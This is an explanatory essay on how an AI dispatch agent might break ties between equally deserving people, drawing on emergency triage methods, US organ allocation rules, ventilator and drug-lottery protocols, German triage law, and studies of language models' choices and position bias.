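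Sensors can create a similar advantage that is harder to see. Suppose a camera checks a crowd once a second. On each check, it has a 90% chance of detecting that Ana needs help but only a 60% chance for Ben, perhaps because he is in shadow. If the checks are independent, the camera will detect Ben's need within five seconds about 99% of the time, so counting missed people would reveal little of the problem. But in the 44% of cases where it detects one person's need before the other's, it detects Ana's first six times out of seven. Designers using detection order therefore have to measure how quickly the system detects need in different groups, as well as how often it misses it.

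The order of messages in an inbox can also determine whom an agent serves first, even if nobody chose it for that purpose. If the newest message is at the top and the agent reads from the top, it starts with whoever wrote last. An agent that checks for messages once a minute may receive several together, already sorted by the sender's name. A language model that reads them as a list may then favour one because of its position.

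People also differ in how soon they can join a queue. John and Millum report the criticism that some Americans get onto transplant lists sooner than others because they have better access to medical care. If so, the date a patient joins the list partly reflects that access. Recording the date more accurately wouldn't help, because the delay happens before the patient joins.

### Why rescuers begin where they stand

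Emergency crews seem to use proximity at accidents with many victims. Under the START method (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment), the first rescuers on the scene ask everybody who can walk to move to a safe area. Then they "Begin Where You Stand", as the training guide *Triage* puts it. Fire Engineering's *START Triage with RPM* explains that this means assessing the closest victim first and spending at most 30 seconds on each person.

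This order applies only to assessment. The rescuer checks a victim's breathing, circulation and mental state, attaches a coloured tag and moves on, stopping only to open an airway or control severe bleeding. The guide warns rescuers not to get involved in treating the first or second patient they meet. Other crews then treat people in the order their tags indicate. Starting with the closest victim saves time, and working through the rest systematically makes the rescuer less likely to overlook someone quiet because somebody else is shouting.

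Position still has some effect. If each assessment takes 30 seconds, the rescuer reaches the twentieth victim after nine and a half minutes, which may be too late for someone with a blocked airway. Another method, SALT, tries to reduce this risk. According to StatPearls, rescuers ask people to walk to a collection point, then ask the rest to wave if they need help, and assess those who cannot move or follow commands first.

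An agent with a backlog of calls can apply the lesson by briefly screening them all before it assigns its last ambulance. It has less excuse than a rescuer on foot for letting position matter, because it can screen many calls at once. START does not support a rule that sends the only ambulance to the nearest person.

### Three reasons to prefer the nearer person

Designers may favour the nearer caller because a short drive improves the chance of survival, because they think nearness matters morally in itself, or because a short drive is convenient. Each reason calls for treating distance differently.

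The effect on survival is real, but the estimates for Ana and Ben already include it. Suppose each minute of driving lowers a caller's chance by 0.02. Ana would have a 0.68 chance if the crew were already with her, and she is four minutes away. Ben would have 0.72 and is seven minutes away. The estimates are then

Ana: 0.68 − 4 × 0.02 = 0.60

Ben: 0.72 − 7 × 0.02 = 0.58.

If the agent now takes off another 0.02 per minute for distance, Ana's score falls to 0.52 and Ben's to 0.44. The tie margin is 0.04, so counting the drive twice turns a tie into a clear win for Ana. It can also deprive Ben of a clear win. If his chance with the crew beside him were 0.79, his correct estimate would be 0.65, enough to beat Ana outright, but the second deduction would lower it to 0.51, just behind her 0.52.

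Using distance only to break ties is a less obvious version of the same error. Ben's three extra minutes have already lowered his figure by 0.06, and his better condition has made up for most of that. The designers have decided that the remaining gap of 0.02 is too small to settle who gets the ambulance. If they then use the three minutes to break the tie, they let a disadvantage they have already counted decide the outcome.

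In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer denied that distance matters in itself. He argued that if someone can prevent great harm without giving up anything of comparable importance, it makes no moral difference whether the victim is a neighbour's child or a stranger thousands of miles away. He allowed that people may be better placed to judge what someone nearby needs. That would be a reason to help the nearer person first, but only because the help would be more likely to work.

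Kamm disagrees. She compares two cases that differ only in distance. In the first, a traveller passes a pond where a child is drowning and can save the child by putting money into a machine that operates rescue equipment. In the second, the traveller learns that a child is drowning in a distant part of the country and can save that child by putting the same amount into the same kind of machine. In both cases, the machine is certain to work and nobody else can help. Kamm thinks the duty to help is stronger in the first case. She suggests that people who are permitted to give special weight to their own lives also have a special responsibility for what happens around them.

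The comparison is a fair challenge to Singer, since neither knowledge nor the chance of success can explain the difference. A defender of Singer can still say that the nearby child is more vivid to us. Even if Kamm is right, her explanation doesn't fit a dispatch service. The agent has no surroundings in the relevant sense, and the nearest ambulance is wherever its last job left it. Ana and Ben are both residents the service exists to help, and it would be strange if it owed Ana more because a crew had just finished a job in her street.

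A shorter journey is convenient for the crew, but it can also free the ambulance sooner for the next caller, who will have a claim to it too. Suppose going to Ana instead of Ben saves six minutes in all, and a life-threatening call that no other ambulance can answer comes in once every ten hours. The chance of such a call during those six minutes is about 1%. If the free ambulance would give that caller a 60% chance of survival, the time saved adds about 0.006 expected lives. Designers can add that amount to the estimate of expected survivors for going to Ana. It may be larger on a busy night, but it doesn't justify always choosing the nearer person.

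### Distance in American organ allocation

The United States has changed its rules on how distance affects organ allocation several times. A 1999 federal regulation, published in eCFR's *Allocation of organs*, bars policies from depending on where patients live or where a hospital has listed them, except as far as other aims require, such as making the best use of organs, avoiding waste and placing organs efficiently. In effect, distance can count as evidence or as a practical matter, but not as a reason in itself.

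For years, lungs went first to patients in the donor's *donation service area*, a fixed territory around the donor. A patient named Holman challenged this in court in November 2017. The court refused a temporary restraining order but gave the government until 28 November to review the policy and report back, according to a letter from HRSA (2017), the federal agency that oversees organ allocation. On 24 November, the national transplant network replaced the service area with the area within 250 nautical miles of the donor (OPTN, *Modifications to the Distribution of Deceased Donor Lungs*, 2018). A 2018 study cited in Cystic Fibrosis News Today's *Woman’s Lawsuit Put Emphasis on ‘Urgency’ in Deciding Organ Transplants in US* found that, before the change, location had affected patients' chances of a lung transplant more than the health of their lungs had.

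Kidneys and pancreases were the last organs to stop being allocated by service area, on 15 March 2021, according to UNOS's *March 15 policy implementation*. The 250-mile circle that replaced the service areas was more consistent, because it applied the same distance everywhere. But patients listed just outside the circle still received offers only after everyone inside had been passed over.

For lungs, the network removed the distance boundary on 9 March 2023 by introducing a single score out of 100, with 10 points for distance. MDedge reports simulations in which scores of this kind reduced deaths on the waiting list by 36% to 47%. The reduction was greatest when distance counted for less and survival after the transplant counted for more. OPTN (2024) found that the transplant rate in the first year was 16% higher than in the year before. The new score changed many things besides distance,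 so this comparison doesn't show how much of the rise came from giving distance less weight.

The network then moved some way back. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) explains that organs were increasingly going to patients outside the official ranking, and that the rise had coincided with the new score. To make the logistics simpler, the board voted on 20 November 2025 to raise the weight of distance to 15 points, and the network began a new monitoring period on 7 May 2026. The change expires after 12 months unless the board adopts or replaces it. The formulas in the two versions give these points:

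| Distance from donor hospital, nautical miles | Points before, out of 10 | Points after, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 15.00 |
| 100 | 8.84 | 13.20 |
| 400 | 8.43 | 12.75 |
| 1,000 | 7.18 | 3.75 |

Along with the move from 10 to 15 points, the board changed the shape of the scale. A patient at 1,000 miles used to score 1.25 points less than an otherwise identical patient at 400 miles. The difference is now 9 points, more than a third of the maximum for medical urgency. Designers who review only the weights in a scoring system would miss a change like this.

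The lung score avoids the double counting described above because it estimates survival after a transplant from facts such as age, diagnosis and kidney function, and counts distance separately. But it measures distance to the hospital that listed the patient, not to the patient's home, so someone who can afford to register at a second hospital may be able to shorten it.

### When an accident can replace a draw

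Before designers let an agent choose between equal claims by an accident, such as who was noticed first or who is nearest, they should find out who could influence that accident, what it correlates with and whether the same people keep losing.

Claimants, operators and designers can all influence who is served. Callers who know that a few seconds could decide the outcome may phone before they are sure they need help. An operator who can delay opening a message can choose who is served. The designers must also decide in advance whether to use call time or distance, because anyone who can pick between them after seeing the callers can usually get the result they want.

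Designers can check whether the rule favours some groups by comparing the people it selects with those it passes over by disability, language, income and neighbourhood. A correlation with something irrelevant to the claims is a defect even if nobody intended it. If the correlation is with something relevant, such as the effect of drive time on survival, designers should include that factor in the estimate of each claim and not count it again.

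Repeated losses matter because a rule can be fair in a single choice and still favour the same people every time, as John and Millum point out about alphabetical order. If callers from outlying houses take part in 100 independent two-person ties, a fair draw will give them between 40 and 60 wins about 96% of the time. If the proximity rule gives them 15 wins, distance is not working as a lottery, even if the designers meant it to.

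| Accident | Who could influence it | What it may correlate with | Do the same people lose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of pressing a call button within easy reach | Patients, slightly | Little, if all can press it equally easily | Probably not |
| Time a call reaches the switchboard | Callers, and anyone who controls the phone queue | Access to a phone, having someone else at home | Some do |
| Time the agent detects a need | Designers and operators | Speech, lighting, location, how often the sensor looks | Often, if detection is uneven |
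| Distance from the nearest ambulance | Whoever decides where ambulances wait | Neighbourhood, rural or urban housing | Usually |

Spiekermann's condition, that the loser could easily have won, also favors serving the first caller over serving the nearest. If Ben called 20 seconds after Ana because he dropped his phone, he could easily have been first. But if he lost because he lives three minutes further from the ambulance station, he would have needed a different home to win.

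Even an accident that passes all these checks is only about as fair as a draw, and software can easily run a draw. The natural lottery makes more sense for a nurse answering bells or a rescuer with no time to toss a coin. An agent that already has both Ana's and Ben's calls could also need a natural lottery if its random-number service fails, and call time is then a better fallback than distance.

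## What hospital triage rules do with ties

Hospitals have the best-documented rules for settling ties between people whose lives are at stake. Before and during the COVID-19 pandemic, American states and hospital groups published protocols for allocating ventilators, and many of them specify who gets the ventilator when two patients have the same priority. Researchers have since applied several protocols to real patients' records, and their results give a rough idea of how many more patients die when a lottery is used.

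### From exclusion to tie-breaker

Other states copied much of their approach from New York, whose current rules are the New York State Task Force on Life and the Law's *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* (2015). A triage officer or committee applies them using data from the patient's doctor, without meeting the patient. As Han and Koch (2020) explain in *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic*, the procedure has four stages:

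1. *Exclusion.* The officer rules out patients whose condition will kill them almost immediately even with aggressive treatment, such as a cardiac arrest that does not respond to standard measures.
2. *Scoring.* The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA, rates six organ systems and adds the ratings into a total from 0 to 24. A higher total means a higher risk of death.
3. *Banding.* Patients with a score of 7 or less are red and have the highest priority. Those with 8 to 11 are yellow, and those with higher scores are blue, along with the excluded patients.
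4. *Tie-breaking.* If there are more red patients than ventilators and no clinical evidence separates them, the officer holds a lottery.

Staff reassess each patient after 48 and 120 hours and may withdraw the ventilator from someone who is not improving. If they have to choose between patients who are equally eligible to lose a ventilator, they again use a lottery.

The other influential model comes from Pittsburgh. Suresh's *How Should We Ethically Allocate Scarce Critical Care Resources During COVID-19 Pandemic?* reports that hundreds of American hospitals had adopted it or were doing so in the spring of 2020. The later version, the University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources during a Public Health Emergency* (2021), excludes nobody. It gives patients one to four points for their risk of dying in hospital, and four more if doctors expect them to die within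 a year anyway. It subtracts a point for front-line essential workers and another for people from very disadvantaged neighbourhoods. Patients with the lowest scores have priority. It recommends measuring risk with a newer score than SOFA, because SOFA had predicted deaths from COVID-19 poorly and overestimated the risk for Black patients.

Hospitals can rank patients by the exact Pittsburgh score or sort them into three bands, and the authors consider both reasonable. But even the exact score groups together patients with quite different risks. Any risk of death from 25% to 49% gets two points, so Ana, at 40%, and Ben, at 42%, get two points each. Callers with survival chances of 0.74 and 0.52 (risks of 26% and 48%) would also get two points each, although the gap between them is eleven times as large.

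### Four ways to settle the tie

New York makes one exception to its lottery. If a child and an adult need the same machine and have equal or nearly equal chances of survival, the child gets it. Han and Koch attribute this to a strong public preference for protecting children. The guidelines reject age as a reason to choose between adults. They also reject first come, first served, because poorer people may lack reliable transport and some minority patients may delay seeking care out of distrust.

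When patients tie, the Pittsburgh policy gives priority to the younger one and draws at random only if they are of similar age. The 2020 version also favoured front-line health workers in a tie, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *UPMC develops 8-point system to allocate scarce ventilators*. The 2021 version moved occupation into the score and widened the eligible occupations to include workers such as bus drivers and grocery clerks.

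Maryland's rule is less clear, because researchers who have simulated it give three different accounts. *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* (Herington, Shand and colleagues, 2024) breaks its ties by lottery. *Simulation of Ventilator Allocation in Critically Ill Patients with COVID-19* (Bhavani, Luo and colleagues, 2021) uses a score based on the Maryland framework and breaks ties by favouring the younger age group, then by lottery. *Winning the Lottery* (Sohmer, Fridman and colleagues, 2025) lists Maryland under first come, first served. Some of these differences may reflect different editions of the protocol, but anyone copying the Maryland rule into software would need to check which text they had.

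In 2020, an international group of intensive care specialists published a consensus flowchart that ranks patients on their general functioning, existing illnesses, organ failure and short-term chance of survival. It uses arrival order only if patients are still tied, with priority going to whoever came first.

Suppose Ana is 40, Ben is 70, and Ben's call reached the switchboard 20 seconds before hers. If the dispatch agent treats their survival chances as tied, these tie-breakers lead to three different results.

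| Protocol | Tie-breaker | Who gets the ambulance |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 2015 | Child before adult, then a lottery | Decided by lottery |
| Pittsburgh, 2021 | Younger patient if the age gap is significant, then a random draw | Ana |
| Maryland framework, as Bhavani and colleagues apply it | Younger age group (under 50, 50–69, 70–84, 85 and over), then a lottery | Ana |
| Consensus flowchart | First come, first served | Ben |

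The wording of the protocols would also make them hard to program. The Pittsburgh document says in one place that age decides between patients with "similar" scores and in another that their scores must be identical. It requires a "significant" age difference but gives only the example of a 45-year-old and an 85-year-old. The New York protocol doesn't define "near equal" chances either. A triage officer can use judgement, but an agent will apply some threshold, and if its designers don't set one, nobody will know what it is until the agent applies it in a case.

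Pittsburgh favours the young because they have had the least opportunity to live through life's stages. The authors conclude that younger patients have "a stronger claim" to the resource. If that is right, the claims were never equal, so age isn't breaking a tie. A designer who accepts the argument should include age when comparing claims and decide how much it counts. If age is used only to break ties, a 40-year age difference decides who gets the resource when scores match but can't outweigh a single point on the score.

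Age also predicts survival. Among the patients Herington and colleagues studied, 90% of those aged 25 to 34 survived, compared with 60% of those aged 75 to 84. Two patients with the same SOFA score may therefore have different chances of survival. If the survival estimate already includes age, using age again as evidence of survival would count it twice.

### The same patients under six protocols

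Sohmer and colleagues tested how much these differences matter by applying six protocols from the early pandemic to nine invented patients who needed ventilators, with three ventilators available. Only one patient, a 28-year-old firefighter, received a ventilator under five of the six protocols. She also qualified under the sixth, Nebraska's, but it had no rule for choosing among the patients who qualified. A nurse with a SOFA score of 14 received a ventilator only under California's protocol, which gave priority to health workers.

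The protocols often disagreed, but Sohmer and colleagues' table shows one match. The Pittsburgh protocol and one from a Florida hospital group both chose a 92-year-old with dementia, a 50-year-old with controlled high blood pressure and the firefighter. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that no two state protocols produced the same result.

The study also says that New York breaks ties by arrival order, which the New York guidelines expressly reject. Four of the nine patients, with scores of 2, 4, 5 and 6, qualified for New York's top band. Under the actual rule, a lottery would have given each of them a 3/4 chance of getting one of the three ventilators. Sohmer and colleagues instead denied the 50-year-old a ventilator because of his arrival order. The study describes him as having low socioeconomic status, and New York had rejected arrival order partly to protect people like him.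 Two investigators applied each protocol independently and discussed any disagreements, but they did not catch the error.

### How many lives a lottery costs

Two larger simulations used real patients' records. Bhavani and colleagues used those of 998 adults with COVID-19 who had received ventilators in the Chicago area between March 2020 and February 2021. They repeatedly drew two patients at random, gave the only ventilator to whichever had priority under the rule being tested, and assumed that the other died. The patient with the ventilator lived or died as they had in reality. The researchers went through the whole group this way 1,000 times for each rule.

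Herington and colleagues used a similar method on 3,707 admissions to hospitals in and around Rochester, New York, between April 2020 and May 2021. About a third of these patients had COVID-19. The table shows the share of all patients who survived when there was one ventilator for every two people.

| Rule | Chicago | Rochester |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery for everyone | 31.1% | 36.3% |
| SOFA in three bands, ties by lottery (New York) | 32.9% | 37.6% |
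| SOFA bands plus points for severe illness (Maryland) | 33.5% | 37.1% |
| Exact SOFA score | not tested | 38.0% |
| SOFA bands plus other illnesses and age (Colorado) | not tested | 38.9% |
| Youngest first | 34.7% | 39.2% |

Choosing everyone by lottery saved 18 fewer lives per 1,000 patients in Chicago than using three SOFA bands, and 36 fewer than choosing the youngest first. In Rochester the differences were 13 and 29. These lotteries ignored prognosis altogether, which most supporters of lotteries do not recommend.

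The Rochester results also make it possible to estimate the cost of using a lottery only for ties. About 86% of the patients had SOFA scores of 7 or less, similar to the nine in ten whom New York's rule put in its top band in the study of 120 patients. If patients meet in random pairs, about 75% of pairs fall in the same band and go to a lottery. Of every 1,000 patients, who form 500 pairs, about 377 pairs are tied. Ranking by exact score saved 3.5 more lives per 1,000 patients than New York's bands, and the two rules can differ only in those tied pairs. The cost is therefore

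3.5 ÷ 377 ≈ 0.009 lives per tie,

or about one life in 108 ties. That is very close to the 0.01 that a coin toss between Ana and Ben would cost.

New York's rule kept about four-fifths of the benefit of using exact SOFA scores, even though it left three-quarters of its decisions to chance. Its wide bands lost so little of that benefit because SOFA is a weak predictor of survival. If a dispatch model predicted survival much better, people tied in the same band would differ more in their chances of survival.

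Herington and colleagues suggest that New York and Maryland saved fewer lives because they had only three or four bands. That explains the gap between New York and exact SOFA scores, but not the other results. Youngest first, with eight age bands, did better than SOFA with 23 levels, and Maryland did worse than New York despite having more bands. What a rule measures seems to matter more than how many levels it has. In Rochester, patients with higher scores for other illnesses were slightly more likely to survive, after adjusting for SOFA, age and a few other factors. Maryland's penalty for severe illness may therefore have kept ventilators from people who would have benefited.

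Bhavani and colleagues report that their three-band rule needed its lottery in 18% of pairs. Two people drawn at random from three bands will match a third of the time if the bands are equal in size, and more often if they are not, so the 18% cannot be the share of random pairs that tied. The survival figures may still be correct, but designers should not use the 18% to predict how often an agent will face ties.

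The effect on different groups depended on the population. In Chicago, Black patients had higher SOFA scores on average, and 29% of them survived under the three-band rule, compared with 33% of all patients. A lottery removed the difference. In Rochester, White patients had the higher scores, and Black patients did slightly better under SOFA-based rules. Youngest first saved the most lives in both places, but in Chicago only 2.6% of patients aged 80 or over survived under it, compared with 24% under a lottery.

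Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating crisis triage*, model patients who arrive one at a time and can lose a ventilator after reassessment. Neither simulation above included these features. Their model follows 2,365 patients through New York City's first surge and compares eight strategies, including a lottery and first come, first served. They describe the method and say they will publish the results separately.

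### What clinicians did in practice

New York State never put its 2015 guidelines into effect during the pandemic. According to Strosberg, this left hospitals' legal position unclear. It also meant that no hospital had official backing to use the state's tie-breaking lottery.

A critical care physician who helped write the Massachusetts guidance concluded in 2021 that protocols of this kind were virtually impossible to follow for ventilators. They assume that a triage officer chooses among a group of patients, but patients arrive one after another. If a patient with middling priority will die without a ventilator and one is free, following the protocol may mean keeping it idle in case someone with higher priority arrives. The first patient would then die even if no such person came. From conversations with colleagues, the physician had the impression that intensive care units had ignored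 the protocols and given a free ventilator to whoever needed one, but knew of no data on the question.

The physician proposed giving nearly everyone a ventilator for a limited trial and withdrawing it from those who did not improve. Doctors would need strong legal protection to do this, because families might object to the withdrawal.

The objection is strongest when a protocol holds a resource back for people who have not yet appeared. It is much weaker against a lottery among people who are already waiting, such as Ana and Ben. But designers who want the agent to keep a vehicle in reserve should expect operators to override the agent, especially when they can hear the caller.

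Patients can wait a few hours for many drugs, so hospitals can collect the names of those who are eligible and choose among them once or twice a day. That makes a formal lottery much easier to run.

### Pittsburgh's drug lotteries

Lotteries for medical care have been rare. *Lottery or Triage?* gives the example of Oregon, which used one to allocate places in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In the spring of 2020, the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC) used a weighted lottery for remdesivir, an antiviral drug that was in short supply. The University of Pittsburgh's *Model Hospital Policy for Fair Allocation of Scarce Medications to Treat COVID-19* (2020) sets out the calculation:

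1. Divide the number of courses available by the number of eligible patients expected before the next delivery. With 25 courses and 100 patients, the basic chance is 25%.
2. Raise the chance by a quarter for people from disadvantaged neighbourhoods and by a quarter for essential workers, or by half for people who are both. Halve it for people whom doctors expect to die within a year from another condition.
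3. Draw a random number from 1 to 100 for each patient. A patient with a 31% chance gets the drug if the number is 31 or lower.

Each patient enters once, so a longer stay in hospital doesn't bring more chances. Patients can appeal a classification they think is wrong, but not the policy itself. The policy gives two reasons for favouring essential workers: they are useful to others, and society owes something to people who accept extra risk. Only the second gives workers a claim to treatment, since being useful doesn't by itself entitle anyone to it.

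White, McCreary and colleagues (2022) report the results in *A Multicenter Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce COVID-19 Therapeutics*. Over 24 days, 21 hospitals had 55 courses of the drug for 93 eligible patients. Staff who could not see patients' demographic details ran one central draw each day and followed the procedure every day it applied. They later halved the chances of patients already on ventilators, when evidence emerged that the drug helped those patients less. Patients from disadvantaged neighbourhoods had, on average, a 57% chance of being allocated the drug, compared with 48% in an unweighted lottery. 61% of Black patients and 59% of White patients were allocated it.

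All 55 courses found a recipient, but the supply ran out for the last three days. White and colleagues had deliberately set the basic chance a little high to avoid leaving any of the drug unused. The formula itself pushes in the same direction, because it raises some people's chances without lowering the basic chance to compensate. In their group, 45% of patients came from disadvantaged neighbourhoods, 20% were essential workers and 9% were expected to die within a year. With 25 courses for 100 such patients, the three original weights would produce, on average,

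25 × (1 + 0.45 × 0.25 + 0.20 × 0.25 − 0.09 × 0.5) ≈ 28 winners.

Lowering the basic chance from 25% to about 22.4% would bring the average back to 25. The actual number would still vary, because each patient has a separate draw. Anyone who falls ill after the supply runs out has no chance, so a badly calibrated lottery partly turns into first come, first served.

UPMC held a second lottery in the winter of 2021–22 for an antibody treatment that protected people with weak immune systems. *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* (McCreary, Essien and colleagues, 2023) reports that UPMC received 450 doses when more than 200,000 people might have qualified. It limited the first draw to the 10,834 people at highest risk and entered those from disadvantaged neighbourhoods twice. People from these neighbourhoods made up 29.1% of the winners, compared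 with 16.6% expected in an unweighted draw.

Only 125 of the 450 winners received the drug. Another 181 declined it, 86 didn't answer repeated phone calls and 46 turned out to be ineligible, for instance because of a recent infection. Of the 41 Black winners, 3 received the drug, compared with 118 of the 402 White winners. The double entries changed who won but had much less effect on who was treated, even though UPMC offered free transport and opened 22 treatment centres. An agent that draws lots should check beforehand, where time allows, that each person is eligible and wants the help. It also needs a rule for choosing someone else when a winner doesn't use the help.

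### Legal limits

The law may forbid a tie-breaker that an ethical argument supports. Pennsylvania's guidance did not allow hospitals to consider race directly when they allocated scarce COVID-19 treatments, so UPMC used neighbourhoods instead. Herington and colleagues describe the legal status of age-based protocols in the United States as uncertain, although these protocols saved the most lives in their simulation. In March 2020, the federal Office for Civil Rights issued a bulletin warning institutions not to deny care on the basis of disability or age.

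Germany tried to settle such questions by statute. In December 2021 its Federal Constitutional Court held that parliament had failed in its duty to protect disabled people from discrimination if intensive care ran short. Parliament responded in 2022 by adding section 5c to the Infection Protection Act. Under this section, doctors could allocate scarce intensive care only according to patients' current, short-term chance of survival. They could not consider disability, age, frailty, quality of life or longer-term life expectancy, and they could not withdraw treatment from a patient who still needed and wanted it in order to give it to another.

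The statute would have ruled out Pittsburgh's preference for younger patients and New York's preference for children. It included no tie-breaker for patients with the same chance of survival.

Doctors challenged the law, and in a decision published on 4 November 2025 the court declared the triage rules void. It held that they interfered with doctors' constitutional freedom to practise their profession and that the federal parliament had no power to enact them. Federal power over communicable diseases covers measures to contain or prevent them, but not rules about how hospitals should cope with the effects of a pandemic. The court did not decide whether survival is the right criterion, whether age may break a tie or whether doctors may withdraw treatment for another patient's benefit.

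Germany's 16 states can replace the rules, but the constitutional duty to protect disabled people that the court recognised in 2021 still applies. The states could adopt different rules, so a system used across Germany may need a different tie-breaker in each state.

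## What language models do when no rule is given

When the law leaves a tie unresolved, as Germany's triage statute did, a doctor still has to choose, and an agent built on a language model will choose too. If its designers haven't written a rule, its choice depends on tendencies the model acquired in training and on the order and wording in which the case is presented. Researchers have measured some of these tendencies by asking models to choose between invented patients, real transplant candidates and job applicants.

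### Kidney patients and a coin that models seldom tossed

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, to choose between two patients who needed the same kidney. Each description gave the patient's age, number of child dependents and drinks per day before diagnosis. The 14 pairs came from an earlier study of people, and each model judged each pair 60 times.

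The models' answers varied much less than people's. On average, 17% of people's answers gave the kidney to the less popular patient in a pair. For eight of the models, the figure was between 0.2% and 6.2%, so each nearly always chose the same patient when asked again.

The researchers then added a third option, "Flip a coin". People chose it at a fairly steady rate across all the pairs, while models rarely chose it. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more than the other models did, but still much less than people. The researchers also replaced the coin with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information". The wording somewhat affected Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but models still rarely chose the third option. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, did not solve the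 problem. At the highest setting, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 chose the coin almost every time, but much of what they wrote was gibberish.

None of the 14 pairs was an exact tie, so a model that never tossed the coin wasn't necessarily making a mistake. In three pairs, the patients differed only in their number of dependents, a factor many allocators would refuse to consider. With no rule, GPT-4o always chose the patient with more dependents, while Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the one with fewer in 65% to 92% of runs, so the choice of model would have affected who got the kidney.

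Some of that apparent preference was probably a tendency to choose the patient listed first. In all three pairs, the patient with fewer dependents was listed first. When the researchers reversed the order, Claude 3.5 Haiku's preferred patient changed in five of the 14 pairs, and in all five the patients had different numbers of dependents.

Dickerson and colleagues also fine-tuned four smaller models, training them further on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, some of whom had tossed coins. They then tested the models on other decisions by the same people. The best, Qwen-3-14B, predicted 45% of the decisions before training and 66% after, about as good as a simple decision tree trained on the same data. None of the four had chosen the coin before training. All of them did afterwards, but more than 60% of their coin tosses came where the person had picked a patient, and they missed more than 75%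 of the tosses people made. People may toss coins inconsistently, which would limit any model's accuracy. Still, designers who want a draw whenever two claims are within 0.04 of each other will do better to write that margin down than to rely on a model to infer it from examples.

### Patients who differ only in past behaviour

Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) got nearly the opposite result in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*. They tested 12 newer models in 19 configurations, since they ran seven of the models both with and without extended reasoning (working through a problem at length before answering). The two patients were alike except that Patient B had smoked, drunk heavily or abused drugs. Patient B had since stopped, and the doctor expected both patients to recover equally well and live equally long.

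The models chose "decide randomly" in 82.6% of trials. Among people, 67.6% gave the kidney to Patient A, who had no such history, 3.2% gave it to Patient B, and about 29% left it to chance. The models agreed with people that patients are responsible for habits like these. But they thought it was much more unfair to base the choice on the habit, rating the unfairness 5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.9 for people.

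Llama 4 Scout was an exception, giving the kidney to Patient A almost every time and never choosing randomly. GPT-5.4-mini was another. It often chose Patient A but picked Patient B in about a fifth of trials, which hardly any people did. When Patient B could not have known the risks, the share of kidneys that models gave to Patient A fell by about two-thirds, whereas people's answers hardly changed.

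Hosseini and colleagues checked whether the wording of the third option explained the result. Across five of the models, "decide randomly" received 79% of choices, "leave it to chance" 78% and "flip a coin" 74%. "Decline to choose" received 59%, which means many models preferred an even chance to no decision. Asking each question in a fresh conversation, without the earlier cases and answers, lowered the share of random choices from 83% to 64%. An agent that opens a new conversation for each emergency is closer to the fresh-conversation condition, in which models named a patient more than a third of the time.

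The researchers also collected explanations from five configurations. When models had rated Patient B highly responsible and still chosen randomly, 97% of their explanations acknowledged the responsibility and then appealed to fairness. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a keyword program classified the explanations, and almost any defence of a random choice will mention fairness or equal treatment. An explanation also may not describe what produced the choice.

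People who favoured Patient A may have thought that smoking weakened Patient B's claim, and so may not have seen the two claims as equal. The models' answers treat the claims as equal, which is a moral position. A hospital that relies on a model's default answer adopts that position without discussing it.

### Why one group of models decided and the other drew lots

Hosseini and colleagues think the two results are compatible. In the earlier study, patients differed in age, dependents or drinking, and models used whichever difference they found. In the later one, the only difference was one that most models decline to use, so those models left the choice to chance.

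Both studies tested drinking. The older models generally favoured the lighter drinker, and the newer ones mostly did not. The most likely reason is that the models in the later study were told that both patients had the same prospects. Without that information, a model can treat heavy drinking as a sign of worse health. A result from hip surgery, where smoking raised the risk of infection and slow healing, fits this explanation. Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended reasoning gave the operation to the non-smoker in 85% of trials, but chose randomly every time for kidneys and lung cancer treatment. Most models didn't shift like this, though, and the difference between the three treatments was not statistically significant.

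When Dickerson and colleagues showed older models each pair in a fresh conversation, Gemini 1.5 Pro always tossed a coin for two of the pairs that differed only in drinking, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B always did so for one. These models therefore tossed more coins in fresh conversations, whereas the newer models chose randomly less often. Perhaps a long conversation strengthens whatever habit a model already has, because the model can see its previous answers.

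The explanation is plausible but untested. Only Llama 3.3 70B appears in both studies, so newer training could explain part of the difference. Researchers could test the explanation directly by giving the same models the same patients with and without the sentence about equal prospects.

If the explanation is right, an agent without a rule will probably send the ambulance to Ana every time, because it can use the difference between 0.60 and 0.58. Neither study tested gaps that small, but nothing in either suggests that a model would decide on its own to treat such close numbers as a tie. The older models followed small differences in age and drinking with hardly any variation.

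### What the order of a list decides

Position bias matters most when nothing else separates the options. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film. The models saw each pair in both orders. In the 27 runs with usable records, they chose the description in the same position both times for 8% to 84% of items, with a median of 40%. Żatuchin counts these items as decided by order.

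That measure exaggerates the bias somewhat, because a model choosing at random would choose the same slot twice in half of all cases. Other results are harder to explain by chance. Llama 3.1 70B chose the first description 92% of the time in one run, and GPT-3.5 chose the second 89% of the time in another. In 18 of the 27 runs, moving a description from one slot to the other significantly changed how often the model chose it. The bias also varied between runs. GPT-3.5 chose the first film summary 11% of the time in one run and 49% in another run of the same task on the same day.

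These are old models, and newer ones do better on questions that have a correct answer. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) moved the correct answer to each of four positions in a standard test and compared scores. With no examples in the prompt, the gap between the best and worst positions was 15.3 percentage points for the small Qwen3-1.7B and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Asking DeepSeek-V4 to think step by step reduced its gap from 8.1 points to 1.5, and models with extended reasoning had almost no gap. The gap also depended on the language, and GPT-5.2's was 20.8 points in Chinese even when it reasoned step by step.

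A low score on this test is much less reassuring for ties than for triage, where some callers are sicker than others. A model could find every correct answer wherever it appeared and still pick the first name whenever two people had equal claims.

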